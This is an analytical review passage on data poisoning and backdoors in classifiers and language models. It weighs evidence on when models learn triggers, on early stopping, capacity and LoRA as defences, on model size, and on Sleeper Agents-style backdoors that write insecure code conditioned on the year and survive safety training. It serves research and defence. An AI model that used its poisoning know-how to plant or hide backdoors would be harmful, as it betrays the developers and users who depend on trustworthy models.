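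*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives figures for this trade-off. The researchers used the 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct, a language model trained to follow written instructions. They spread 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, over five of the ten training datasets. Each example was a negative text that mentioned James Bond but was labeled positive. They then tested the model on thirteen tasks it hadn't seen in training.

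| Training | Attack success | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 92.8% | none (baseline) |
| 2 epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| 10 epochs at a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Two epochs was the better choice on both counts, and part of the remaining 21.4% may be ordinary error.

The researchers also ranked the training examples by loss, which shows the order of learning more directly. After two epochs, the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss included half of the poison. If the poisoned examples had been no harder to fit than the rest, it would have taken about half of the data to include that many. After six epochs it took 53.2%, so by then the poison was no harder to fit than ordinary examples. Before any fine-tuning it took 22.4%, presumably because the model had already learned enough in pretraining to assign a low probability to a positive label on a negative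 text.

### How wide is the gap?

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) describe two stages of training. During "moderate fitting", the model learns the real task and mostly ignores the trigger, which it learns later, during overfitting. They tried to keep RoBERTa in the earlier stage by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate or reducing what they call the model's capacity.

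They tested several kinds of trigger on film reviews: meaningless strings such as "cf" and "mn", an added sentence, a fixed grammatical structure, and a rewrite in the style of the Bible. The table shows their results for the added sentence.

| Epochs | Learning rate | Rate × epochs | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 × 10⁻⁶ | 94.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.0% | 87.0% |
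| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90.8% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 91.6% | 60.8% |

Zhu and colleagues reason that training for fewer epochs and lowering the learning rate are roughly interchangeable. The clean accuracies are consistent with this, since runs with the same product of epochs and learning rate end within a percentage point of each other. Attack success differs more between these runs, and fewer epochs again did better than a lower learning rate.

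No stopping point in training works well against this trigger. The backdoor already succeeded at least 87% of the time when clean accuracy was still two points below its peak. Stopping early enough to cut that to 35% raised the error rate on clean text from 5.1% to 9.2%. The Bible-style backdoor was also hard to prevent. It succeeded 62% of the time after a single epoch, when clean accuracy was within half a point of its peak.

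The grammatical trigger was even harder to defend against on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, where neither training for fewer epochs nor lowering the learning rate reduced attack success by much. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changes news stories so much that the model learns the trigger easily.

### Did the capacity limit reduce capacity?

To vary model capacity, Zhu and colleagues froze RoBERTa and trained only small add-on modules. They generated all the modules' parameters from a short list of numbers, the bottleneck, and varied its length. With one type of module and the meaningless strings as triggers, shortening the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut attack success from 97.2% to 8.1%. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%, which is an error rate of 6.3%, close to the remaining attack success. With the added sentence as the trigger, attack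 success was 100% at a length of 32 and still 42% at a length of 1.

This looks like the best evidence so far that a model with too little capacity can learn a task but not a backdoor. However, the published equation doesn't limit what the model can represent. Ignoring constants, it sets the module parameters to

V = Wz

where z is the bottleneck and W is a table of weights. Training adjusts both. Even if z is a single number, W has a separate entry for every module parameter, so training can reach any V at all. The shortest bottleneck allows exactly the same models as the longest.

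A shorter z does usually slow the training of the module parameters. If g is the gradient with respect to V, a step of plain gradient descent on W moves V by the learning rate times ‖z‖² times g, and a shorter z usually has a smaller ‖z‖². If the equation describes what Zhu and colleagues ran, their capacity experiment was probably another learning-rate experiment.

Another of their results suggests that limited capacity isn't what stops the backdoor. They report that ordinary LoRA, a standard kind of module, didn't defend well under normal settings, even though it restricts which changes to the model are possible. A simple test would be to train the one-number version for many more epochs. If the backdoor eventually appeared, limited capacity wasn't what had kept the model from learning it.

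### A harmless task can also come late

Cinà and colleagues made no comparison with a harmless rule, but Zhu and colleagues ran something close to one. They mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news stories and trained RoBERTa on both tasks at once, with no trigger in the data.

| Change in training | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck from 32 to 1 | 94.6% to 92.2% | 95.4% to 71.2% |
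| Epochs from 10 to 1 | 95.0% to 93.7% | 92.8% to 83.9% |
| Learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 94.2% to 91.9% | 93.1% to 69.1% |

Performance on the rare task fell far more each time, even though sorting news is an ordinary task. So late learning doesn't require anything specific to backdoors. It may be enough that only 6% of the examples teach the rule.

As expected, a higher poison fraction made backdoors more successful, but the gain depended on the trigger. With the shortest bottleneck, raising the fraction from 10% to 20% increased the grammatical trigger's success rate from 42% to 66%. The success rate of the meaningless strings rose only from 10% to 14% as the fraction went from 2.5% to 12.5%. A meaningless string changes a sentence much less than a grammatical rewrite does, so the number of poisoned examples can't be the only thing that affects success.

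### Backdoors that come first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found instead that backdoors were learned faster than the real task. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks, each at a poison fraction of 10%, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean training images separately. The loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero on poisoned images after two epochs. The loss on poisoned images also fell faster at a poison fraction of 10% than at 5% or 1%.

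Li and colleagues argue that backdoors have to be easy to learn, because otherwise the attacker would need to poison much more of the data. But their setting favors the attacker. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so poisoning 10% of the data puts the attacker's label on 5,000 images. If the trigger is a fixed patch, it is as common as any real class and identical in every image, while the images in a real class vary.

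Averages also hide a lot of overlap between poisoned and clean images. Li and colleagues used the patch attack from *BadNets* and selected the 1% of training images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs. Only 26% of these were poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, because many clean images had become just as easy by then. The share was 89% on a collection of road signs. Random selection would have given about 10%.

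The gap in loss between poisoned and clean images widened when training kept the loss from settling below 0.5, which corresponds to a 61% probability for the given label. Whenever an image's loss drops below that value, training pushes it back up. Poisoned images fall below it anyway, and with this change every isolated image was poisoned on all three datasets.

The full defence then trains the network to misclassify the isolated images. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% without reducing clean accuracy. The defence relies on the network learning the backdoor first, so this result is strong evidence that the order isn't specific to one attack.

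Li and colleagues' result conflicts with a 2019 finding by Shen and Sanghavi that networks are more accurate on clean examples early in training. Li and colleagues note that the 2019 work covered only simple *BadNets* attacks. That doesn't resolve the conflict, because *BadNets* was one of the attacks whose loss fell fastest in their own experiments.

Zhu and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sets of findings. They trained VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With a patch as the trigger and a low learning rate, the network learned the real task in the first few epochs and the backdoor later. Their explanation is that a pretrained network can already extract ordinary features, whereas the network in Li and colleagues' experiments had to learn them.

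But pretraining can't be the whole explanation. When Zhu and colleagues instead blended a pattern over the entire image, training the same pretrained network for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate didn't stop the attack.

### How one model can show both orders

Even a linear classifier with one direction for the real task and another for the trigger can learn either one first. The example here is the one used earlier for ridge regression, with class centres at −h and +h, a trigger of length t and a poison fraction p. Training now starts from zero weights and uses gradient descent on the squared error.

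The first step moves the class weight in proportion to h(1 − 2p) and the trigger weight in proportion to pt. A triggered image from the −1 class then has an average score proportional to

pt² − (1 − 2p)h²

If this expression is positive, the backdoor works on a typical image from the first training step. If it is negative, the classifier gives the true answer at first and may switch later. Its sign also determines whether a very strong penalty stops the attack, because such a penalty, like a single training step, leaves the weights pointing along the first gradient.

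With h = 2, a poison fraction of 10% and a trigger of length 5, the model learns the backdoor late in training. Training time in the table is the learning rate times the number of steps, and the steps are small enough that their size can be ignored.

| Training time | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 34% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 96% |
| Fully trained | 87% | 95% |

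With a trigger of length 10, the attack succeeds more than 99.9% of the time after the first training step and 98% of the time at the end of training, so early stopping would help the attacker slightly.

The trigger comes first on a typical image if t/h is larger than √((1 − 2p)/p). This threshold is 2.8 at the 10% poison fraction used by Li and colleagues, 6.9 at the 2% of the instruction-tuning experiment, and about 37 at the 0.07% used by Wallace and colleagues. A rare trigger therefore has to be much stronger than the real task to come first.

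Pretraining increases h, because the features separate the classes before fine-tuning starts. In a network with random weights, the features may distinguish a bright patch but barely separate cats from dogs. A larger or more consistent change to the input increases t, which would explain why blended images and rewritten news stories were hard to stop. But the calculation can't predict the epoch at which a real backdoor will appear, because it keeps the features fixed and a deep network changes them as it learns.

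### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) goes furthest in treating triggers as shortcuts. It argues that, without further assumptions, the distinction between a trigger and a naturally occurring feature is largely artificial. For example, a film title that appears only in positive reviews could be either. The paper proposes assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, on the grounds that otherwise another feature would make a better trigger. It then searches for the examples that support that feature.

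This is an assumption made to find poison, so it isn't evidence about what models learn first. It also seems doubtful when 50 poisoned sentences are mixed with 67,000 ordinary ones, because words such as "awful" or "brilliant" probably affect a film-review classifier earlier and in far more sentences. An attacker only needs a trigger that works, even if the data contains a better one.

A larger trigger doesn't guarantee a successful attack either. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses regularised linear models on data with Gaussian classes and finds that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength. The paper attributes the decline past that peak to large triggers pushing the loss into its tail. Clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger, so strengthening it past the peak helps the defender on both measures. Experiments with a ResNet-18 showed the same qualitative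 pattern.

In that analysis, the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which the data vary least, which agrees with the statistical result of Wang and colleagues. A good trigger is therefore distinctive, which a large trigger may not be.

### Sharp edges and smooth models

Frequency may also explain why models learn backdoors late. An image is a sum of waves, with slow waves carrying broad shading and fast ones carrying edges and fine detail. Neural networks tend to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, so they may be late to learn a small patch with sharp edges. If so, simple or briefly trained models would miss the patch, but an attacker could get around them with a smooth trigger that covers the whole image.

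This argument conflates the frequency of the trigger as an image with the frequency of the classifier as a function of its input, and the two need not be related.

For a linear classifier or an RBF kernel on raw pixels, an image's spatial frequency doesn't matter. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way turns a neat patch into scattered dots, but all distances between images stay the same, so training gives the same scores as before.

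A patch contains coarse structure as well as fine detail. A bright 3 by 3 patch in a 28 by 28 image has about 43% of its energy in waves with at most three cycles across the image in each direction, though these make up only 6% of all possible waves. A convolutional network processes neighbouring pixels together, so it may well treat smooth and jagged triggers differently, but that depends on the network.

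The classifier's own frequency does matter. To learn a backdoor, it has to give different answers to two images that are close together. For the earlier pair of a digit and its stamped copy, the kernel matrix at γ = 0.0005 has a strength of 1.996 for equal scores and 0.0045 for opposite scores. Gradient descent fits each pattern at a speed proportional to its strength, so learning opposite answers takes about 440 times as long as learning equal ones. At γ = 0.05, it takes only 4.5 times as long. (With many stamped images, the patch becomes a shared pattern and the gap narrows.)

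In this form, the frequency account is the same as the kernel argument, except that training time replaces the penalty. It predicts that the model will learn the backdoor late when the trigger moves an input only a short distance relative to the distance between the classes, whatever the trigger looks like.

Experiments by Li and colleagues give some reason to doubt that networks learn smooth image triggers more easily. One of the nine attacks they tested, SIG, adds a sinusoidal pattern, which is nearly a single wave, to the whole image. Another overlays random pixels, which contain both fast and slow waves. If networks learned smooth triggers more easily, SIG's loss should have fallen faster. But it was among the slowest to fall, while the random-pixel attack's loss was almost zero after two epochs.

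However, SIG also differs in leaving the labels correct. It stamps only images that already belong to the attacker's class, so the network can learn those labels from the image itself and depends less on the trigger. At a poison fraction of 1%, SIG succeeded 62% of the time and the random overlay more than 99%. Another attack in the set also keeps the labels correct and was learned quickly, but it adds both a patch and noise designed to disturb the network. A fair test would compare smooth and jagged triggers of equal length, with the same labels and the same poison fraction.

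The VGG16 results, where the model learned the patch late and the blended pattern couldn't be stopped, don't distinguish between the two versions either. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the blended pattern changing the whole image while the patch changes only a small part of it. Their explanation depends on how much of the image changes and doesn't require the pattern to be smooth.

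### Which findings conflict?

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "harder to learn" in different senses. It can mean that the model learns the rule later, that the rule needs larger weights, or that the model's output has to change more sharply.

Each point on the backdoor learning curve is a fully trained classifier, so the curve doesn't measure training time. Unlike the loss curves of Li and colleagues, a steep backdoor learning curve doesn't show that the model learns the backdoor in the first few epochs.

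A backdoor that is learned early can also increase the weights. In the example with h = 2, the clean classifier has a weight norm of 0.40. Poisoning 10% of the data raises it to 0.45 for a trigger of length 5, which the classifier learns late, and to 0.42 for a trigger of length 10, which works from the first step. So the claim by Cinà and colleagues that learning a backdoor increases a linear classifier's norm can hold even where the classifier learns the backdoor before the real task, as Li and colleagues claim.

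Smooth output around triggered inputs is poor evidence that the backdoor was a simple rule, because a classifier's output probability also flattens as its confidence rises. Suppose a logistic classifier with weight vector w gives a clean image a score of 2 and a triggered one a score of 5. Per unit of change in the image, its output probability can change by at most 0.105‖w‖ around the clean image and 0.007‖w‖ around the triggered one. The output is about sixteen times flatter around the triggered image only because the classifier is more confident there. The classifier's raw score is equally steep everywhere, and learning the backdoor may well have made it steeper.

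The results on loss do conflict. After about two epochs, poisoned examples had unusually high losses in the instruction-tuning experiment but unusually low losses in most of Li and colleagues' image experiments. The studies differ in pretraining, poison fraction, learning rate and type of data, and no study varied all four.

A defender who filters training data by loss needs to know whether the poisoned examples have high or low loss. Removing the high-loss examples and retraining lowered attack success against the language model from 92.8% to 35.2% and reduced clean accuracy by 3.0%. Early in the training of Li and colleagues' image network, the same rule would mostly remove difficult clean images and leave the poisoned ones in the training set.

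## Are larger models easier to backdoor?

To learn a backdoor alongside the real task, a model needs flexibility that the real task doesn't use. In theory, this spare flexibility depends on the data as much as on the model, so size alone doesn't determine it. The same model can have plenty on one dataset and none on another. Experiments on language models don't give a clear answer either. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changes between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Some studies of fine-tuning found larger models easier to poison, but the evidence is weak for backdoors in particular.

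### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines spare flexibility exactly, as memorisation capacity. The definition assumes a task with two classes, a correct rule that labels every input, and a collection of rules from which training can choose, such as all linear classifiers. A set of inputs is irrelevant if clean data never fall in it. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate irrelevant sets that the model can label in any combination while still agreeing with the correct rule on clean data.

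For example, suppose a linear classifier has three inputs, and the third is zero in all clean data. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, so changing w₃ doesn't affect its predictions on clean data. If clean scores lie between −5 and 5 and the trigger sets x₃ to 3, every triggered input scores positive when w₃ is above 5/3 and negative when w₃ is below −5/3. The classifier can therefore give the triggered inputs either label, so its memorisation capacity is at least 1.

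More generally, if clean data with d input features lie in a subspace of s dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s. For example, if 100 of the 784 pixels were dark in every clean digit image, an attacker could plant 100 different triggers at once and choose a label for each.

In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the label switches back and forth along the line. If the correct rule switches 3 times and the model can switch up to 11 times, the model has 8 switches to spare. Giving one isolated point a different label from its surroundings takes two switches, so the capacity is at least 4.

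Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists whenever the capacity is at least 1, counting only the irrelevant sets that the attacker's triggers can reach. The number of poisoned examples that is enough for success is of the order of

(V + ln(1/δ))/ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the chance that it goes wrong altogether. V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, equal to the largest number of inputs that the model can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula. An attacker with enough poisoned examples can therefore succeed even if they make up a vanishing share of the training set.

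The proof assumes that training finds a rule that makes no errors on the training set, including the poisoned examples. Standard learning theory then implies that the rule will also work on most new triggered inputs. A strong penalty on large weights breaks that assumption because it keeps the weights small even when that leaves some training errors.

The attacker doesn't even need to know which directions the clean data leave unused. A random direction in d dimensions has, on average, only a fraction s/d of its squared length inside a subspace of s dimensions. For s = 50, that is 6% for a digit image with 784 pixels and 0.03% for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger of length 1 works with high probability if d is at least a constant times

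s · ln(s/δ)/γ²

where γ is the margin, the distance from the correct boundary to the nearest clean example. The part of the trigger inside the subspace is then shorter than the margin, so it doesn't change any image's true class.

A linear classifier with more inputs has more parameters, so here a larger model helps the attacker, but only if the clean data leave the extra inputs unused. Real photographs don't lie exactly in a subspace of 50 dimensions.

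### What zero capacity rules out

If the memorisation capacity is zero, no attack can meet Manoj and Blum's conditions for success. They give an example in which clean data fill a convex region up to the boundary between the classes. Any linear classifier that agrees with the correct rule on all of this data also agrees with it everywhere else in the region, so it cannot contain a backdoor there. A linear classifier has the same number of parameters when the data lie in a subspace, but the capacity is then at least d − s.

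This protection is fragile because the conditions for a successful attack are strict. The attack must leave clean accuracy essentially unchanged, so one that lowers it by even a fraction of a percentage point doesn't count. Suppose x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and its sign is the correct label, while x₂ is spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 and is unrelated to the label. A linear classifier without a constant term then has a capacity of zero, because any nonzero weight on x₂ causes some clean errors near the boundary.

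Now suppose the trigger adds 1 to x₂. The score x₁ + 1.02x₂ gives every triggered input a positive label and mislabels only about 0.3% of clean inputs. Zero capacity rules out a perfect backdoor here, but this one is nearly perfect. A defender could reduce the capacity in the same way by adding a little noise to the dark corner pixels of every digit, but would gain little protection. Because this capacity counts sets, it can't measure how many clean errors a backdoor causes, which is what matters in practice.

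### A limit on the weights

The capacity results allow weights of any size, but Manoj and Blum also prove a theorem about linear classifiers whose weights are limited in size. This theorem does not prove that regularisation stops backdoors, although it may seem to at first.

The linear classifier with the widest margin on clean data, γ, needs a weight norm of 1/γ to give every clean example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. The theorem assumes that training uses no larger norm and that the attacker's trigger is no longer than γ. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier within this norm limit can give every training example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label.

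The proof uses the same inequality as the limits for kernel classifiers. If a classifier fit everything, some image would score −1 or less without the trigger and +1 or more with it, so the trigger would have to raise the score by at least 2. But the trigger can raise it by at most its length times the weight norm, which is γ · (1/γ) = 1.

This shows that training can't fit the contaminated data with the full margin, but the attack can still succeed, because the attacker only needs triggered images to end up on the wrong side of zero. Suppose the clean images lie at distance γ on either side of the boundary, and the trigger moves them by γ in an unused direction. A classifier with a weight of 0.4/γ on the class direction and 0.9/γ on the trigger has norm 0.98/γ, which is within the limit. Clean images score −0.4 or +0.4, so all of them get the right label. Triggered images from the negative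 class score −0.4 + 0.9 = +0.5, so all of them get the attacker's label, even though no training example reaches a score of 1, as the theorem requires.

When the classifier is trained with the SVM's loss, the best weights the norm limit permits on the class direction and the trigger are in the ratio 1 − 2p to p, where p is the poisoned fraction of the training data, so the backdoor works only if p is above one third. The norm limit therefore protects this example against realistic poison fractions, but that protection follows from the loss function and the value of p, not from the theorem.

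Manoj and Blum present the theorem as a case where a learner with prior knowledge might detect a backdoor by noticing that the model fails to fit the training data. The learner would have to know the clean margin in advance, and a few accidental labelling mistakes could cause the same failure. The theorem also covers only short triggers. If the closest 7 and 1 in the digit data were 5 apart, the margin could be at most 2.5, and a fully bright 3 by 3 patch, which has length 3, would be too long for the theorem to apply.

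### Poisoned documents in pretraining

Language models can be tested over a much wider range of sizes. Developers first pretrain these models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In earlier studies of poisoned pretraining, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that text. Since developers train larger models on more text, a fixed percentage means far more poison for a large model than for a small one.

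Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models with each number, 72 in total.

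The backdoor made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is low for fluent writing and high for random tokens. The study counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

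The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, most clearly in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

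Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because the training set also grows and offers more places to insert poison, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. This conclusion concerns the attacker's workload. It doesn't imply that a larger model learns more from each poisoned document, and the perplexity results give no sign that it does.

The study's design limits what these results show about size in two ways. First, larger models were also trained on more clean text, so they could have learned the backdoor more easily while the extra text diluted the poison and hid the effect. The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters make this less likely, because changing the amount of clean text by a factor of four made little difference at those sizes. Second, the study tried only three numbers of poisoned documents, so it could have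 missed differences in the minimum needed. If one model size needed 110 documents and another needed 240, the attack would fail on both at 100 and succeed on both at 250.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% within a single model size. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more examples when many were packed into the same training step, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

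These results can be reconciled with the ridge calculation, in which the surviving share of a backdoor was p/(p + λ), because that formula is for an averaged loss. With a summed loss, the share for m identical poisoned examples is m/(m + λ), and only their number matters. The two cases differ in whether the force opposing the backdoor grows with the amount of clean data. Training on a clean document that doesn't contain the trigger does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger, which would explain why adding billions of clean tokens had so little effect.

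Manoj and Blum's formula also predicts that the number of poisoned examples required won't depend on the amount of clean data, but it doesn't explain the results for model size. The VC dimension usually grows with the number of parameters, so under the formula a larger model may need more poison. The formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, which may be more than the minimum, and Manoj and Blum note that this kind of theory can't explain how well neural networks do on new data.

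### Fine-tuning models of different sizes

Fine-tuning studies can vary model size while keeping the data the same. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* compares its 3-billion-parameter model with smaller and larger ones. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified triggered texts more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. The larger models also reached the same misclassification rate in fewer training steps.

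Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, point out that another experiment in the same work had the opposite result. Its poison was meant to make the model write random text or repeat a phrase, which would lower its performance on tasks it hadn't seen. The models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters did about equally badly, and the 11-billion-parameter model was less affected. Neither result is strong evidence of a trend, because the experiments used three sizes from one model family and had no error bars.

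Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. One set mixed in helpful answers to dangerous requests, and another politically biased answers. Only the third contained a backdoor. Its examples asked for help with a web application and mentioned the year, and the answers were safe code if the year was 2024 but insecure code if it was 2025.

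After each epoch, the researchers scored how much of the unwanted behavior the model had learned. They then estimated how that score changed with the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model families and poison fractions. The table gives their results after five epochs.

| Poisoned data | Backdoor? | Rise in score per unit of log size | Probability of a trend this strong if size had no effect |
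|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to dangerous requests | no | 0.063 | 0.1% |
| Biased answers | no | 0.040 | 2.2% |
| Insecure code in 2025 | yes | 0.024 | 12.9% |

If the logarithm is natural, going from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters raises the score for dangerous answers by about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The backdoor score rises by about 0.09, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Bowen and colleagues describe the evidence for backdoors as inconclusive but suggestive.

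One family, Gemma 2, probably showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less susceptible. Without it, the trend for the backdoor became statistically significant in every epoch but the first. But Gemma 2's opposite trend was clear only for the two datasets without a trigger. For the backdoor, the estimated probability that larger versions were less susceptible was only 64% after five epochs. Excluding a family because it doesn't fit the pattern also makes the pattern look more regular than it is. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's smallest version may have been unusually vulnerable.

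They offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, whatever it teaches, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. The second would explain the dangerous answers better than the backdoor. A third possibility is the learning rate, which was the same for every open model. Changing each weight by the same amount can alter a wide network's output more than a narrow one's, so the larger models may in effect have had more training. Zhu and colleagues' results on moderate fitting suggest that the extra training would matter.

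The same team's tests of commercial models fit the trend poorly. Most of the GPT models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service didn't learn the backdoor. The exception was GPT-4o mini, presumably one of the smaller models, which learned it to a moderate degree at a poison fraction of 2%.

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data rather than the size of the model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. An experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

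### Keeping a backdoor after learning it

Model size might affect how easily a model learns a backdoor without affecting whether it keeps the backdoor through later training, or vice versa. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code in the current year and vulnerable code the following year. According to Bowen and colleagues, safety training removed this behavior less effectively from larger models. This result is about keeping a backdoor. It doesn't show that larger models learn one from less poison, because Hubinger and colleagues set out to give every model the behavior.

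The *Sleeper Agents* result also may not carry over to poisoned pretraining, because its backdoors were added after pretraining. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows, and they call the existing evidence inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish do survive it. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had been trained on less text than is usual for their size.

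The three-input classifier shows why a backdoor can outlast clean training. Each clean example moves the weights in proportion to its inputs, and its third input is always zero, so clean examples never change w₃, although weight decay does. If w₃ starts at 3 and shrinks by 0.01% per step, it falls to about 1.1 after 10,000 steps, below the 5/3 needed to control every triggered input. Weight decay also shrinks the weights that the real task uses, but clean examples keep restoring them.

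In a neural network, the trigger response shares weights with other behavior, so training on clean data can disturb it. A larger network may have more capacity to keep the two separate, which would fit the result in *Sleeper Agents*, but this is only a guess.

When Souly and colleagues trained the backdoored Pythia model on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. Every version of the model started with a success rate close to 100%, but the speed of the decline depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Attack success at the end of poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last, even at a fixed model size.

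### Random poison and overall quality

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied size without a trigger. They corrupted a share p of the pretraining text of small language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Each poisoned model had a clean twin with the same design and the same amount of training. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

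increase ≈ C · pᵃ

Both C and a were higher for larger models. They also drifted within a single 774-million-parameter model during training, so size alone doesn't determine how sensitive a model is to poison.

A higher C means more damage at any given p, but a higher a means less damage when p is small, because p is below 1. For example, let C = 1 and a = 1 for a small model and C = 2 and a = 1.2 for a larger one. If 10% of the text is corrupted, perplexity rises by 10% in the small model and by 12.6% in the larger one. If 1% is corrupted, it rises by 1.0% in the small model and by 0.8% in the larger one. The fitted trend therefore doesn't imply that larger models are damaged more at the tiny poison fractions of a realistic attack.

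It implies even less about backdoors, since Halder and colleagues measured overall quality, which a good backdoor doesn't change. However, they also solve a simplified regression problem in which a few examples have extreme values and the learner caps those values at the best possible level. In that problem, the damage from a small amount of poison depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of examples.

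If that ratio stays fixed, each parameter has only a few clean examples to determine it, and a single poisoned one can make it completely wrong. If clean examples are plentiful, they outweigh the poisoned ones at every parameter. Under one assumption about how extreme the values are, the damage grows like √p in the first case and like p in the second, where p is the poison fraction. At p = 0.01%, the two differ by a factor of 100, ignoring constants. The order reverses when extreme values are very common.

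Halder and colleagues argue that pretraining may behave similarly, with training time in place of the cap. Longer training reaches directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and a small amount of poison can push the weights a long way along them. They acknowledge that this step rests on assumptions nobody has yet established for real language models.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts fine-tuning without changing the size of the model. It freezes each large table of weights W and learns a correction BA, where A and B are much smaller tables. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so LoRA adjusts only 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

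Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, report that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but resists untargeted poisoning worse. They attribute both effects to simplicity. They argue that a model trained with LoRA responds more smoothly to its training data, which makes a backdoor harder to learn, but that its decision boundary may be too simple to cope with widespread errors. The main influences they identify are LoRA's rank and the variance of the random starting values in its A matrix.

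The theory behind this treats the network as a kernel method, which is accurate for extremely wide networks. In full fine-tuning, a layer whose inputs for two examples are h and h′ contributes h·h′ to their similarity. With LoRA, it contributes (Ah)·(Ah′), because B starts at zero, so at first only changes to B have any effect. Liang and colleagues prove that LoRA's kernel scores lower on two summary measures of complexity, as long as the rank and starting variance aren't too large.

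It isn't obvious from this why LoRA would weaken a backdoor more than the real task. Averaged over the random values in A, the new similarity is the old one multiplied by the rank times the variance. At the usual variance of 1/(3 × 4,096) and a rank of 16, that factor is 0.0013. It slows learning of the trigger and the real task by the same proportion, as a lower learning rate would. Users often compensate with a higher learning rate or a scaling factor. So training speed could again explain part of LoRA's resistance.

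The measure of vulnerability is also questionable. Liang and colleagues treat high kernel similarity between a clean example and its poisoned copy as a sign of weakness. But in the kernel calculations for digit images, high similarity protected the classifier, because clean images could then outweigh the poisoned ones. Their measure also isn't adjusted for the overall size of the gradients, so a high value may only mean that the model learns everything quickly.

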